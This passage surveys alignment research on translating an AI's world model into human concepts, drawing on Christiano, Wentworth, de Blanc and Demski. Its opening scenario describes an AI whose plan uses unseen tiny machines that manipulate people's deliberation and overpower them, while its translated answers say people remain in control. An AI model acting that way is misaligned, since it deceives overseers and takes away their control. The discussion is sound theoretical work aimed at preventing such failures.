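Christiano considered such a case in 2021, in which an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. The translation map c leaves out the machines, so in human terms people appear to be in control. In the AI's own model, the machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers built from them are steering the future. An AI that translated its beliefs correctly might still say yes when people asked whether they were in control. It might also say that they were free to deliberate as they wished, even while the machines were manipulating them.

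Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think that it was probably manageable. His main reason is that people don't have to evaluate the whole plan straight away. They can ask their AI to keep them safe, protect their ability to deliberate and keep their options open. If their deliberation goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then decide whether they are really in control.

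He also argues that the machines can't spoil people's deliberation without having effects that human concepts can describe. Suppose they slightly bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. As an illustration, imagine 10,000 such events, each with a 52% chance of favouring paperclips when the human model says 50%. No single event would look strange. But about 5,200 would favour paperclips, and in the human model the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 30,000. People could therefore tell that something was wrong without knowing how the machines worked.

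To notice this, someone has to know which events favour paperclips, and perhaps only the AI does. Christiano replies that if the AI is causing the trouble, or could prevent it, it must understand something about what the changes will lead to. The AI might know this only through abstract reasoning about the distant future, or by simulating the computers that the machines form. In either case, people need a trustworthy account of the consequences, but it doesn't have to explain how the machines work.

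On Christiano's tentative view, events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. He adds the condition that people are otherwise competitive with their AI, meaning that the help they can trust is about as capable as the system that might cause the problem. The argument also requires answers that come from c, because the answer from the indirect map c* would be that deliberation was going well whenever the cameras showed it going well.

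### Valuing what you cannot observe

*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. People mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer and don't observe directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. Wentworth models a person as choosing the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)].

Here X is the set of variables in the person's world model, u(X) is how much the person values them, do(a) means carrying out action a, and E is the average over what the person thinks might happen. People can act only on this estimate, but they want u(X) itself to be high. For instance, they want others to be happy, not just to look happy.

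People may never find out whether they got what they wanted. In Wentworth's example, someone pays to have their name on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a worker removes the plaque just before launch, the customer will probably never know, but would be unhappy if they found out.

An AI that used c could report the missing plaque, because people understand plaques. The harder case is something people would care about but have no concept for. Suppose the computers built from tiny machines contain minds that suffer, and people's concept of suffering covers only humans and animals. This counts as a consequence people understand only if c extends their word "suffering" to the new minds. If it doesn't, the translated answer will be that nobody is suffering. People might correct this after long deliberation, but the suffering would already have happened.

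Wentworth argues that an AI can't avoid the difficulty by choosing one world model, because the human model would give poor predictions and the AI's own model may not contain the variables that people care about. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, although there are no ghosts. Wentworth accepts that many concepts carry over. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different world model could discover the pattern that people call "tree".

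### Extending a concept to a new world model

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal assigns values to the states of its world model. If the agent replaces that model, it can't evaluate the new states until it translates the goal. Developers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions, because the set of possible perceptions doesn't change. But perceptions are only a proxy for the changes that people want in the world, and c* has the same flaw.

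A review published with Wentworth's post proposes a formal solution. It treats the person as someone who is still learning, whose values belong to a coarse model that is loose enough to fit many possible worlds. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must then come with a map ι from its states to the coarse ones. If r gives the value of each coarse state, the value of a detailed state s is

r(ι(s)).

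Someone can then learn atomic physics and still care about their diamond, because each hypothesis about atoms has to specify which arrangements count as "diamond in the vault". This works well if the coarse model can accommodate whatever the person discovers. It is less helpful when several ways of mapping the detailed model onto the coarse one fit equally well, or when a discovery shows that the coarse model was mistaken.

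In a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Demski gives the example of depression. People talk about it as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose a treatment restores someone's sleep and energy but not their mood. If depression is a single cause, there should be a definite amount of it left. If it is a set of problems, how much is left depends on the weight each problem gets, and the old concept may not determine those weights.

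An AI in this position should not simply convince people that depression has been cured, but returning to the cruder model would make it worse at treating patients. Demski suggests that it should aim for estimates of the real condition that people have reason to trust even when they disagree, as someone might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. But people would have to be good at judging whether the AI deserves that trust, and it may be harder to judge than a psychiatrist.

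Demski also develops the example of ghosts, in which people are honest and diligent in order to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep these values, give up every value they had explained in terms of ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway. If they trusted their own likely reaction, an AI could predict it and act accordingly. But Demski imagines people who don't trust it and would want to know how they would react if they were wiser. The AI then needs to know which idealised version of them to consult.

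### Can the other questions wait?

Christiano and Wentworth disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind for the AI. Wentworth's AI pursues what people value, so it needs to know what each valued variable refers to before it acts. Christiano's AI protects people while they work out what they value, so it only has to translate a few concepts correctly at first, such as safety and good deliberation. His optimism depends on the assumption that the other concepts can wait, which would be false if the plan did irreversible harm in the meantime, as it would to suffering minds inside the tiny computers.

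Good deliberation is also harder to define than the location of a diamond. For example, the altruist with the egoist novel would have to know whether reading it was part of deliberating well. A comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests approaching such questions in small steps. People could start with changes they already trust, such as removing the risk of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict, and let the people who result from each step choose the next. This is more reassuring than handing everything to a vastly enhanced mind. But the comment concedes that the method quickly becomes less useful once people have dealt with the most urgent problems, and that even the early steps involve value judgements, for instance because they can change who has power over whom in a group.
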